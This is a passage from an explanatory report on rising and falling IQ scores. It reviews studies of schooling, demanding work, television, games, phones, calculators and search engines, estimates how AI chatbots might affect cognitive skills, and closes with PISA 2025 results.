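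Comparing children around a cutoff date avoids that problem. Two children born a few days apart are practically the same age, but if the cutoff falls between their birthdays, one has had an extra year of school. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within each grade, and treat any extra jump between grades as the effect of school. The estimated effect is large partly because many of these studies used tests of what schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic. A year of school added 6.2 points on those tests, compared with 3.8 on others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether these children kept their advantage as adults.

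Studies of policy changes found lasting effects in adults. The estimated gain per extra year of schooling was 1.7 IQ points for people tested at 18 and 2.4 for people tested at 71, a difference that chance could explain. But raising the school-leaving age affects only pupils who would otherwise have left, and an extra year may raise scores less for those who already planned to stay.

These studies mostly can't show whether schooling raises general ability or a collection of skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* examined this question using data from 1,091 Scots who took tests at age 11 and again at about 70. People with more education gained more on some tests than on others, and a model in which education acts directly on particular skills fitted the scores better than one in which it acts through general ability.

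### Norway's longer schooling and Sweden's test dates

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and its municipalities made the change in different years. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used this to study 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, with military test scores from about age 19. Their calculation was, in essence,

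effect of the reform = change in scores where it had just arrived − change in scores elsewhere over the same years.

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the national rise, which was happening with or without the reform.

The reform added 0.60 points to the average score but only 0.163 years to average schooling, because most boys already stayed beyond the old minimum. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.7 points for each extra year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 5.5. When Brinch and Galloway included the last group of pupils before the reform, some of whom had already moved to the new schools, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. They also repeated the analysis as if the reform had come two years earlier or later, and found no significant effect.

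The figure of 3.7 points may overstate the effect of time spent at school. Before the reform, a boy who stayed on might take a one-year practical course. Afterwards every municipality had to teach a standard academic curriculum, so some boys studied different things as well as staying longer. The 0.6-point effect of the whole reform doesn't depend on which change mattered.

Average scores rose by 1.6 points across these birth years, so the reform explains over a third of the gain. This is one of the few cases in which researchers have traced part of the Flynn effect to a specific cause. The result also fits the idea that such gains level off. The reform could not raise average scores further once every municipality had adopted it, and in the register of brothers described earlier, average scores hardly changed among men born between 1960 and 1965.

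Sweden's army testing made it possible to study the effect of each extra day of school. The army required nearly all young men to take four mental tests near their eighteenth birthday, and it scheduled them according to the capacity of its six centres and the available transport. Two men with the same birthday could therefore take the tests months apart, and the one tested later could have had many more days of school. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) compared 128,617 of these men, all still in academic secondary schools. It allowed for birth date, parish and expected graduation, the only facts about each man that the army used to set his date. After that, the number of school days had no relation to a man's earlier grades or his parents' education, as one would expect if the dates were effectively random.

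Ten extra school days raised scores by 1.1% of a standard deviation on synonyms and 0.8% on technical comprehension, both tests of crystallised knowledge. Over a 180-day school year, that comes to about 3 IQ points on synonyms and 2 on technical comprehension. Extra days of holiday added almost nothing. On the two fluid tests, spatial ability and logic, scores rose slightly with age, but school days helped no more than holidays.

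Other studies find that school improves fluid reasoning. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), a study of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, found similar gains on fluid and crystallised tests. Among the policy changes Ritchie and Tucker-Drob reviewed, the gain was 2.3 points a year on fluid tests and 1.0 on crystallised ones, but the difference was not significant.

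Age may explain the conflict, since teaching might improve reasoning at 10 but not at 18. The Swedish method could also miss a slow effect. If school gives pupils a habit of abstract thinking that keeps developing in the holidays, the comparison will count that growth as an effect of age. I therefore take the Swedish result to show only that a few more weeks of lessons at 18 improve what schools teach directly and don't noticeably improve reasoning.

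### Whether extra years explain the rise

How much of the rise in IQ scores schooling could explain also depends on how fast schooling increased. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz calculated that Americans born in 1951 had 6.2 more years of education than those born in 1876, or about 0.8 more years per decade. Multiplying this rate by the IQ gain per year of schooling gives the following.

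| Estimate used | Points per year of school | Predicted rise per decade | Share of a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score taken into account | 1.2 | 1.0 | About a third |
| Policy changes | 2.1 | 1.6 | Just over half |
| Norwegian reform alone | 3.7 | 3.0 | All of it |
| School-entry cutoff | 5.2 | 4.2 | More than all of it |

The estimate from policy changes suits this purpose best because it describes what happens to adults when a government keeps young people at school longer. It suggests that extra schooling could account for around half of the rise, assuming each added year raises IQ as much as the last. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say no rigorous study has tested that assumption. The true share could be larger, because the policy studies compare people within one society and so may miss part of the social multiplier described earlier. Ritchie was cautious, telling Education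 Week (2018) that schooling was a plausible "mechanism of the Flynn effect in general".

Longer schooling can't be the whole explanation, because scores also rose among young children. An eight-year-old in 1980 had spent about as long at school as an eight-year-old in 1950. *The cognitive impact of the education revolution* proposes that school became more demanding as well as longer. It analysed American mathematics teaching and found that the curriculum required more reasoning of children born later in the century. This could help explain why fluid scores rose so much, even though few schools teach figure puzzles.

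### Why scores fell when schooling did not

Norwegian men born in 1989 scored 2.9 points lower than those born in 1975, even though they had a right to more schooling. In 1994, Norway gave every 16-year-old the right to three more years of education, starting with those born in 1978. If only the number of years of schooling mattered, scores should have held steady or risen.

School could still be responsible for the fall in scores if each year added somewhat less to the skills the test measures. If each of twelve school years adds 2 points, school contributes 24 points in total, and the average would fall by 2.9 points if each year's contribution shrank by about 12%.

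Nordmo and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind when they attribute the fall in number scores to schools moving away from hand calculation. The school-entry studies make this believable, since an extra year of school most improves the skills that schools teach directly, and those skills would presumably decline most if schools taught them less. The explanation would also account for why figure scores didn't fall. The dates roughly fit too. Norway introduced a national curriculum that gave problem-solving its own place in mathematics in 1987, when boys born in 1975 were about 12.

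But the arithmetic test switched to multiple choice at nearly the same time, so a break in the scores at that point could be due to either the new format or a change in mathematics teaching. A change in mathematics teaching wouldn't explain why vocabulary scores also fell, or why younger brothers lost ground in small families but hardly at all in large ones.

The explanation fits less well outside Norway. Danish conscripts' scores fell in the early 2000s on a test of letter patterns, verbal analogies, number series and geometric puzzles, none of which depends much on long division. The German pupils whose scores fell after 2012 were solving sequences of abstract figures. Schools demanding less reasoning of every kind could explain these declines too, but that would need evidence that lessons changed in this way in each country.

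The curriculum explanation is still little more than a reasonable guess about Norwegian arithmetic, because nobody appears to have tested it as rigorously as Brinch and Galloway tested longer schooling. Their method works only when some places change before others, and a national curriculum normally reaches every school at about the same time.

School closures during the pandemic provide some evidence of how lost instruction affects intelligence test scores. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* reports on 424 German pupils who were tested in 2020, after six months of disruption. They scored well below similar groups from 2002 and 2012, though that gap could include any decline that had begun before the pandemic. When the same pupils took the test again in 2021, after another disrupted school year, they had improved by the usual amount for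 their age. If lost lessons had caused the whole gap, one would expect it to have widened.

### Demanding work

Sternberg's evidence that demanding jobs develop adults' minds comes from Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who interviewed 3,101 employed American men in 1964 and 687 of them again in 1974. They rated how much thought and independent judgement each man's job required. They also measured the men's "intellectual flexibility" using figure tests and practical questions, such as what to consider when choosing between two sites for a hamburger stand.

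The effect of work on thinking is hard to isolate because people choose their jobs and employers choose whom to hire. A flexible thinker is more likely to become an engineer than an assembly-line worker, so engineers would score higher even if their work had no effect on them. Kohn and Schooler tried to estimate the effects in both directions at once. In their 1978 analysis, the complexity of a man's current job affected his flexibility about a quarter as strongly as his own flexibility ten years earlier did. Flexibility had a larger but slower effect on job complexity, as flexible men moved into more complex jobs over the decade.

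Schooler and two colleagues followed the survivors and their wives into the 1990s. They again found that people who did complex work had better intellectual functioning later, and the effect was stronger than it had been when the same people were younger.

These results depend on how well the statistical model separates the two influences. After Kohn and Schooler corrected for measurement error, men's flexibility in 1964 correlated at 0.93 with their flexibility in 1974, which left little change for work to explain. Because nobody assigned the jobs at random, an unmeasured factor such as declining health could also have both pushed a man into simpler work and dulled his thinking.

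Studies of retirement can partly avoid the problem, because pension rules push people out of work at ages they didn't choose. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. People remembered fewer words from a list where pension rules encouraged early retirement. This supports the idea that stopping work weakens memory, but countries with early pensions differ from the others in many other ways, and retirement changes many things besides the mental demands on a person.

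Demanding jobs became more common during the twentieth century, so work may have contributed to rising scores among adults. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest work could also help people keep what they gained at school. But Nordic conscripts take their tests at 18 or 19, when few have had a full-time job. Work can't have directly caused the rise or the fall in their scores, although it may have affected how their parents brought them up and which skills seemed worth learning.

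### Instruction and practice with AI

Teaching and practice can change people's test scores. They can improve for decades and then get worse, unlike a deficiency, which a country can correct once. An AI tutor that made pupils work on well-chosen problems could raise scores, and a chatbot that did those problems for them could lower scores, though this does not show that either has happened.

The Swedish figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI could change scores. If pupils let a chatbot do so much of their schoolwork that they lose the equivalent of one school day a week, or 36 days a year, they would lose about 0.6 IQ points a year on a vocabulary test, at 1.1% of an SD for every ten days. A tutor that added the equivalent of one day a week would raise scores by the same amount. Over ten years, either change would come to 6 points, about what Norway might lose in thirty years at its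 measured rate of decline. This assumes that the effects add up from year to year and that the results for 18-year-old Swedes also apply to children, neither of which anyone has shown.

In a trial of eight school weeks, the same pupils would lose the equivalent of eight school days, or about 0.13 IQ points. A simple trial would need more than 100,000 pupils in each group to detect so small a difference reliably. Trials of AI tutoring can measure how well pupils learn a particular lesson, but an ordinary trial that found no change in IQ would not rule out a slow gain or loss of this size.

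For adults, the effect would depend on which parts of a job AI takes over. Kohn and Schooler's findings suggest that an accountant's thinking should benefit if AI handles data entry and leaves more time for difficult judgements, but should suffer if AI makes the judgements and the accountant only passes them on. Job titles and years of education would stay the same in both cases, so researchers would have to record what people still do for themselves.

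## Studies of television, games, the internet and other tools

Since the 1950s, screens have filled more and more of children's time outside school, and many writers blame them for falling IQ scores. They argue that television, games, computers and phones took up hours that children used to spend reading, playing and doing homework, so children got less practice at the skills those activities build. A related explanation is that tools such as calculators and search engines do mental work that people used to do themselves. Chatbots are relevant to both explanations because a teenager can use one to pass the time or to avoid thinking.

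Smartphones arrived too late to have started the decline. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, the year Norwegians born in 1989 turned 18. That cohort had the lowest average in the Norwegian records, so the measured fall came from young men who had grown up without smartphones. Television, video games and calculators arrived early enough to have played a part.

### Television in American cities

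Comparing children who watch a lot of television with children who watch little is a poor way to find its effect, because the result can depend on which family differences the researcher adjusts for. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) shows this with American school data from 1965. Heavy viewers scored higher than light viewers when Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for family background, such as race and parents' education, but lower when they adjusted for signs of wealth instead.

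The researchers used the uneven spread of television as a natural experiment. American regulators stopped licensing new stations in September 1948, because existing ones were too close together and interfered with each other, and started again in April 1952. Some cities therefore got television years after others. Bigger and richer cities tended to get it first, so the researchers adjusted for population and income. The remaining differences in timing looked close to accidental.

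The pupils in the data were about 11, 14 and 17 years old. In a city where television began in 1948, all three age groups had it throughout early childhood. In a city where it began in 1951, the 17-year-olds had spent their first three years without it, while the younger pupils had always had it. If early viewing does harm, those 17-year-olds should do unusually well compared with younger pupils in the same city. The researchers subtracted the gap between age groups in cities that got television early from the gap in cities that got it later, the same method used in the study of Norway's longer schooling.

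Dividing the result by the younger pupils' extra years of preschool television gives an average gain of 0.02 SD per year, or 0.3 points on the IQ scale. That is too small to distinguish from zero, but the sample of more than 300,000 pupils was large enough to rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD a year. Over the five years from age two to six, television might have raised scores by 1.5 points, and it is unlikely to have lowered them by more than about 2.5.

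The estimates differ by subject in a plausible way. Reading scores rose by almost 0.06 standard deviations for each year of preschool television and general knowledge scores by about 0.07, both on the edge of statistical significance. Mathematics scores fell slightly and spatial reasoning scores hardly changed, and chance could explain both results. The verbal gains were largest among children whose families mainly spoke another language at home, those whose mothers had not finished high school, and non-white children.

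Almost every pupil in the study could receive television by the age of six, so the results concern only the preschool years. But it would be hard to argue that television in general lowers IQ, since American scores rose by about 3 points a decade while it spread to nearly every home.

### Commercial television in Norway and Italy

Norwegian evidence points the other way. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, compared municipalities that got cable television at different times. Cable brought commercial channels, which showed more light entertainment. Boys with more exposure did worse on the conscription tests and were less likely to finish high school. The effects were largest for exposure before and during primary school. Girls were as likely to finish as before. Reading may explain the difference. Markussen wrote in a newspaper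 column that, in surveys of how young people spent their time, boys with access to cable read significantly less, while girls did not.

These boys were born between 1974 and 1987, almost exactly when Norwegian scores turned from rising to falling. No other possible cause considered so far fits the dates as well. The design also rules out outdated test words as the reason for a difference between boys with and without cable, because boys tested in the same year faced the same words.

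Cable probably explains only part of the national fall. Average scores fell by 2.9 points. If half of all boys had cable and nothing else changed, cable would have to have lowered those boys' scores by 5.8 points to produce the whole fall. That is about as much as the policy studies described earlier would predict from losing nearly three years of school. Cable could explain the lower vocabulary scores more easily than the lower arithmetic scores, since children meet most uncommon words when reading.

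In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, grew in the early 1980s by buying local stations. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) mainly studied whether the network won him votes when he later entered politics, but they also examined how it affected children's minds. Mediaset's channels showed soap operas, action series, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and had no news programmes until 1991. The public channels concentrated on news, education and political discussion.

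In 1985 Mediaset's 1,710 transmitters reached about half the population, and by 1990 nearly everyone could watch. Durante and colleagues calculated how strong the 1985 signal was in each municipality and controlled for how strong it would have been on flat ground. The remaining differences came mostly from chance features of the landscape, such as a hill that blocked reception in one town but not in the next.

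In 2012 an international survey tested Italian adults' literacy and numeracy. Among those who were under ten in 1985, a television signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with scores about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. On the IQ scale that would be 3 to 4 points, from only a few extra years of light entertainment. People who were older in 1985 showed no significant effect.

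There is some reason to doubt a loss that large. The survey covered 4,598 Italians of all ages, so far fewer had been exposed as small children. The 95% interval for numeracy runs from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate, and the one for literacy includes zero. The same researchers had military test results for 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978. In those records, a stronger signal lowered scores by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the standard deviation was around 1.5 steps, this is at most about half an IQ point.

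The two results don't strictly conflict. The conscripts were 7 to 12 when the signal was measured, and younger children may be more affected. The military score also drew partly on a personality questionnaire, so it is a crude measure of ability. Still, the much larger sample suggests a real but small average loss. The loss was concentrated among weak scorers, and the share of men who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points from a base of 2.4%.

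### What viewing replaced

These studies can all be right, because an hour of television has no fixed effect. Roughly,

change in skill = hours watched × (what an hour of viewing teaches − what an hour of the replaced activity would have taught).

In 1959, researchers surveyed two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading or at the cinema, and 13 fewer sleeping. Television mostly replaced activities that teach little of what a school test measures. American children who heard no English at home probably learned more from an hour of English-language television than from whatever it replaced.

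In Norway, boys gave up reading for light entertainment. Hernæs and colleagues' estimates also suggest that boys from educated families lost the most, as one would expect if television replaced better activities for them. The effect also depends on what children watch. In an American study, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2019) found that preschool children who could receive *Sesame Street*, which teaches letters and numbers, later did better at school.

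More recent evidence fits this account less well. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched region by region from analogue to digital television, which raised the number of free national channels from 7 to almost 50. *TV Digital Transition in Italy and the Impact on Pupils' Academic Performance* (Caria, Checchi and Paolini, 2025) found that the switch lowered pupils' test scores in nearly every grade and subject, although foreign-born pupils gained, especially in literacy. Children of graduates lost less than others, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern. When England made the same switch, test scores rose, mainly among poorer and weaker pupils, according to a study by Adrián Nieto Castro that Caria and colleagues describe.

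Both switches brought a mixture of programmes. In Italy the new channels included seven for children's entertainment and six for culture and science, so the difference may lie in which of them children watched, though nobody has shown this. The safest conclusion is that a change in what children watch can raise or lower scores slightly. To attribute a national decline to media, researchers therefore need evidence about particular programmes and what they replaced, and only the Norwegian study comes close to providing it.

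### Games, phones and older people online

Video games are less likely than television to explain falling IQ scores. Bruno Sauce and colleagues (2022) studied 9,855 American children aged 9 and 10 and tested about half of them again two years later. They allowed for family circumstances and genetic differences associated with cognitive ability. Children who had spent one standard deviation (SD) more time gaming gained about 0.17 SD more in intelligence over the two years, or 2.5 IQ points. Time on social media made no difference. Watching videos also appeared to help, but that result disappeared after the researchers adjusted for parents' education.

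Nobody assigned children to play games, so the study doesn't prove that games raise intelligence. Children whose reasoning is developing fast may enjoy harder games and play longer. Many games also require players to react quickly and track moving shapes, which may help with some subtests but not with essay writing. But if gaming had caused the decline, a large study of this kind should have found at least some sign of harm.

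School phone bans offer better evidence of cause and effect, though the evidence concerns grades and exam results, not IQ. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared English secondary schools before and after they banned phones. Exam results improved by about 0.06 SD, and the gain came from the weakest pupils. Dany Kessel and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in Sweden and found no improvement. Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges, in which some classes had to hand in their phones at the door. Grades in those classes rose by about 0.09 SD.

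So phones in class probably distract some students, and weaker students more than others. A classroom ban doesn't change phone use on evenings and weekends, so these trials can't measure the effect of growing up with a phone. They also test whether people learn less when interrupted, not whether they lose the ability to concentrate.

Older adults who use digital technology have a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, according to Jared Benge and Michael Scullin's (2025) analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 people. This result, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of evidence on people and AI by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), does not support the fear that digital technology wears out the mind. Part of the association may arise because people whose memory is failing tend to give up computers. These adults had also learned to read, calculate and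 find their way long before they owned a smartphone, so their experience is a poor guide to children who have yet to learn those skills.

### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

Someone who stops practising a mental skill because a tool does the work will usually get worse at it. The dispute is about how far the loss spreads to other skills.

Calculators have the longest record. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of calculators in classrooms, and Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54. Margondai and colleagues summarise the two reviews as showing that pupils who used calculators got better at operations and problem-solving. In Ellington's review, the clear gains came when pupils could use the calculator during the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but showed no harm. Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who used calculators had better pencil-and-paper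 skills in every grade except the fourth, when American children are about nine and still learning basic arithmetic. In that grade, sustained calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back.

These results could be consistent with the fall in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic, because in most of the trials pupils used calculators alongside ordinary arithmetic lessons. If a school system responds to calculators by teaching less hand calculation, its pupils also lose practice. The trials show that calculators do little harm to pupils who still practise without them, but they provide little evidence about pupils who don't.

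The "Google effect" is the idea that people remember less when they expect to be able to look things up. In one experiment by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues (2011), people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase their notes remembered more of the trivia than those who believed it would save them. Newspapers took this as evidence that search engines were damaging memory.

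Margondai and colleagues note that parts of this finding have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in a large project that repeated prominent social-science experiments. That project tested another of Sparrow's claims, that hard questions make people think of computers. The result about saved notes may be more reliable, at least when people trust the computer to keep them. Even so, it concerns a few dozen facts that people had a reason not to learn, and it doesn't show that they lost the ability to memorise.

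Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) found that drivers who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. Spatial memory also declined more over the next three years in those who used it most. Few other studies have followed unaided ability over time, but only 13 of this one's 50 drivers came back for the second test. While satellite navigation was spreading, scores for mental rotation, a related skill, rose among the American website volunteers and fell among Spanish students, so the IQ record shows no clear sign of a wider spatial loss.

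None of these studies shows that when people relied on a tool for a skill and got worse at it, their general reasoning also got worse, but few looked for this effect. To find out, researchers would need to follow people for years and test them on tasks the tool doesn't help with, such as figure puzzles for habitual calculator users.

### The argument that schools gave up on memory

In their chapter *The Memory Paradox* (2025), Barbara Oakley, Johnston and colleagues argue that the loss did spread. Oakley teaches engineering and is known for online courses on how to learn, and her co-authors include the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. They blame the reversal in IQ scores on schools no longer making pupils memorise things at the same time as devices made it easy not to.

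Their argument begins with how the brain learns. One memory system holds facts that people can state, and another holds skills they perform without thinking. With practice, knowledge becomes available through the second system too. A child who at first recalls with effort that 4 × 3 is 12 eventually knows it automatically, and can see at a glance that 12/3 is 4. This leaves working memory free for the harder parts of a problem. A child who always uses a calculator never makes that change, so even reducing a fraction takes up attention that the rest of the problem needs.

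Knowledge held in memory also lets people notice mistakes. Oakley and colleagues describe a calculator that shows 500 for 5 × 10. Someone who knows the multiplication tables expects 50 and is surprised, and the brain uses that surprise as a signal to learn. Without that knowledge, the wrong answer isn't surprising. In another of their examples, a nurse who can't multiply types a wrong number and gives a patient ten times the intended dose. They also say that people who look everything up remember where to find information and mistake this for knowing it.

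Oakley and colleagues then write that Western schools had moved from drill towards critical thinking by the late twentieth century, on the principle that pupils could always look things up. To document the change, they counted phrases in books and measured the tone in which American writers used the word "rote". The tone was neutral in the nineteenth century and became much more negative from the 1960s. Calculators spread in the 1970s, followed by computers and the internet. People born after about 1975 went to school during these changes, and scores in several rich countries began to fall with those cohorts. According to the chapter, scores fell most for vocabulary and general knowledge. Scores kept rising in poorer countries, which had been slower to give up traditional teaching.

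The Norwegian dates fit the explanation well, but the American dates don't. The evidence that schools turned against memorisation comes from American writing. The shift was under way in the United States by the 1960s, yet American IQ scores rose at about the same rate before and after it, and were still rising, more slowly, between 2008 and 2023. For the Nordic countries, where the falls are best documented, the chapter gives no measure of how much pupils memorised in 1970 or in 1995.

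French scores are also weak support. The fall the chapter cites came from outdated test questions. The adults tested were born between about 1946 and 1978, so most had left school before the internet reached classrooms, and many before pocket calculators did.

The pattern across subtests provides the strongest support for the argument but also raises its most serious problem. The Norwegian losses were in words and arithmetic, as expected if pupils had stopped memorising words and number facts. But outdated test words and less hand calculation would also explain the losses, without any wider theory of memory. For the United States, the chapter cites the website study described earlier as evidence that vocabulary declined between the 1970s and the 2010s. But that study covers only 2006 to 2018, and its scores also fell on abstract patterns and on letter and number series, where knowing facts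 helps little.

The German pupils' scores are even harder to explain by lost knowledge, because they fell on figure puzzles. Pupils don't need to remember dates, definitions or multiplication facts to continue a sequence of shapes, so forgetting them can't directly explain the fall. If the switch from paper to computers caused it, the German result isn't evidence for or against the argument. If the decline is real, something other than lost knowledge must have caused it.

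The earlier rise in scores is also hard to attribute to memorisation. Oakley and colleagues point out that scores rose fastest when schools still taught by memorisation. But the largest gains were in fluid reasoning, which rote practice trains least. If memorisation had driven the rise, we would expect knowledge scores to have risen most.

Their closest evidence to a test comes from Taiwan, where they say mathematics results fell when schools tried letting pupils discover methods for themselves, and recovered when schools returned to direct teaching. This is relevant evidence about teaching mathematics, but it applies to national IQ only if learning mathematics raises IQ. They cite research suggesting it does, which is plausible given how much a year of schooling adds to IQ. Even so, this doesn't show that the change in teaching was large enough to reverse a national trend.

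Oakley and colleagues concede much of this, writing that "correlation isn't causation" and that several causes probably combined. They are less careful in their introduction, which says that considerable evidence suggests the two changes have "actively contributed" to the decline. Their account of why a pupil who never practises arithmetic will be bad at it is well supported, but they link it to the decline only through a coincidence in dates that holds in some countries. A proper test would compare districts that dropped memorisation in different years, as Brinch and Galloway did for longer schooling.

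### What AI takes over

AI might harm general reasoning even if earlier tools did little harm to it. Margondai and colleagues, like Sternberg, point out that generative AI can take over some of a person's thinking, including composing, and add that it adapts to its user. They treat the idea that these features make AI more harmful than earlier tools as a hypothesis with early, limited support.

A chatbot can do more of a word problem for a pupil than a calculator can. A pupil who uses a calculator to work out when two trains will meet must still read the problem, decide which quantities matter, choose the calculation and judge whether the answer makes sense. A pupil who photographs the page for a chatbot can skip all these steps and copy out the explanation as well.

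| Tool | What it takes over | What it leaves to the user | Effect on unaided ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Choosing the calculation | Little harm if lessons in arithmetic continue |
| Search engine | Storing facts | Combining and judging them | Disputed, and limited to the facts themselves |
| Satellite navigation | Planning a route | Driving | Worse spatial memory in one small study |
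| Autopilot | Routine flying | Watching for trouble and responding | Weaker diagnosis and decisions |
| Chatbot | Any or all of the steps in a written task | Asking and checking, if the user bothers | Early and disputed evidence |

Aviation may be the closest precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) on pilots who fly with a high degree of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills stayed largely intact, but they got worse at the mental tasks of keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Those tasks are closer than long division to what people now hand to chatbots. But the pilots were trained adults who had fallen out of practice, whereas pupils who use AI may never learn the skill at all.

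Chatbots can take over steps that occur in almost every kind of mental work, such as working out what a question asks, planning an answer and checking it. Losing practice at these steps could therefore do wider damage than losing practice at arithmetic, and the narrow losses in the Norwegian record might understate the risk. But among the Scots described earlier, education seemed to improve particular skills more than general ability. If practice mostly improves the specific skills people use, losing practice might mostly weaken those same skills. Neither the IQ record nor the studies of earlier tools can settle how far the losses would spread, because no earlier tool took over so many of these steps in so many subjects.

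The television studies suggest that a chatbot's effect on a child will depend on what the child would otherwise have been doing. A pupil who would have written an essay alone loses an evening's practice if a chatbot writes it. But one with nobody at home to ask might have given up after ten minutes, so a chatbot's explanation may help that pupil far more than the work it replaces. Average results from schools where most pupils have educated parents could therefore be wrong for other pupils, even about whether chatbots help or harm.

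A chatbot can also be set up as a tutor, like Khanmigo, so the same model can give practice to one pupil and take it away from another in the same classroom. Researchers could learn something about television's effects by recording which towns had a signal, but they will learn much less about AI's effects from knowing who has access to it.

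## International surveys of school and adult skills

Few IQ scores date from after 2022, and almost none come with information about how people use AI. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds, helps with both problems. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, runs PISA and published the 2025 results on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and other economies, such as Hong Kong, took the test and answered questions about chatbots.

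### What PISA measures

PISA tests whether pupils can apply what they know in reading, mathematics and science, for example by judging whether a graph supports a claim. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) compares the sampling to an opinion poll. Each country tests a chosen sample, and together the pupils represent about 33 million 15-year-olds in school. This is a big advantage over the American website described earlier, where anyone could take part. Schools can still drop out, however, and Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that incomplete responses from American schools may have biased the US results in either direction.

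PISA points are easier to compare with IQ points when both are expressed in standard deviations. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, 258 science points separate the top tenth of pupils from the bottom tenth in an average member country. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 100 points, so a change of 10 PISA points is about as large, relative to the spread of scores, as a change of 1.5 IQ points.

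This converts the units but doesn't make PISA an IQ test. The two are related, because following a long text or a graph takes reasoning, and quick learners learn more from the same lessons. Pupils who do well in one PISA subject also tend to do well in the others (correlations of 0.80 to 0.88), much as people who do well on one IQ subtest tend to do well on the rest. But PISA scores depend heavily on what schools teach. A country that cut its chemistry lessons would probably lose points in science even if its pupils were just as good at figure puzzles as before.

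PISA averages can also move much faster than IQ. Uzbekistan's science score rose by 83 points between 2022 and 2025, the equivalent of 12 IQ points, and Latvia's reading score fell by 45, the equivalent of nearly 7. Norwegian conscripts' average IQ score fell by less than 3 points over 14 birth years. Teenagers in Uzbekistan can't have become that much better at reasoning in three years. Better teaching, more effort or a change in who took the test is a more believable explanation.

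The OECD also tests adults' literacy and numeracy in a survey called PIAAC, which supplied the 2012 scores in the study of Italian commercial television. Unlike school tests, repeated adult surveys can show whether people lose skills after they leave school. People born in 1982 turned 30 in 2012 and 41 in 2023, the year of the latest round. If their average score drops more than earlier cohorts' did at the same ages, disuse is a plausible cause. But chatbots had been public for about a year at most in 2023, so that round is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring AI's later effects.

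### How much of the fall came before chatbots

Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. Outside the OECD, they fell by 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics but were broadly stable in science. The reading decline in OECD countries would equal about 4 IQ points in a decade.

The 2022 test was effectively the last one before chatbots, so the table splits the decade there. The figures for 2015–2022 are approximate because they come from subtracting the later change from the total.

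| Subject | Earlier course | 2015–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Peaked in 2012 | −14 | −14 |
| Mathematics | Roughly level from 2003 to 2018 | −13 | −9 |
| Science | Peaked in 2009 | −4 | −3 (could be chance) |

Half of the decade's fall in reading scores and more than half of the fall in mathematics scores came before chatbots. The share for reading is larger when measured from the 2012 peak. Thomas (2026), in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*, gives a reading average of 501 in 2012 and 466 in 2025, and about three-fifths of that loss had happened by 2022.

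Reading scores fell by about 1 point a year from 2015 to 2018, 3 points a year from 2018 to 2022, and nearly 5 points a year after that. The faster decline after 2022 could be evidence that AI is harming reading, but mathematics scores fell at about 3 points a year both before and after 2022, and science scores hardly changed. Chatbots can do mathematics and science homework as easily as essays, so it isn't clear why AI would have sped up the decline in reading alone.

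Primary schools also showed signs of the decline. In *PISA 2025*, a guide to the results, the OECD's education director Andreas Schleicher (2026) compares them with scores from PIRLS, a reading test for children who are mostly 9 or 10. Most of the falls in teenagers' reading had already appeared in PIRLS scores at those earlier ages. Children took the PIRLS tests in 2016 and 2021, before they could have used a chatbot.

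The OECD doesn't attribute the decline to a single cause. School closures during the pandemic, an obvious candidate, fit the differences between countries poorly. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020 and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change. Teachers say they spend 16% of class time keeping order, up from 13% in 2018, yet pupils described science lessons as more orderly in 2025 than in 2015. More children also miss school regularly than before the pandemic.

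Screen time doesn't neatly explain the fall in reading scores either. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that between 2022 and 2025, when reading scores were falling fastest, the share of pupils who spent more than two hours a day on digital leisure outside school fell by 6 percentage points. But pupils spent a larger share of their screen time on social networks, so what they do on screens may matter more than how long they spend on them.

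### Long texts and hasty answers

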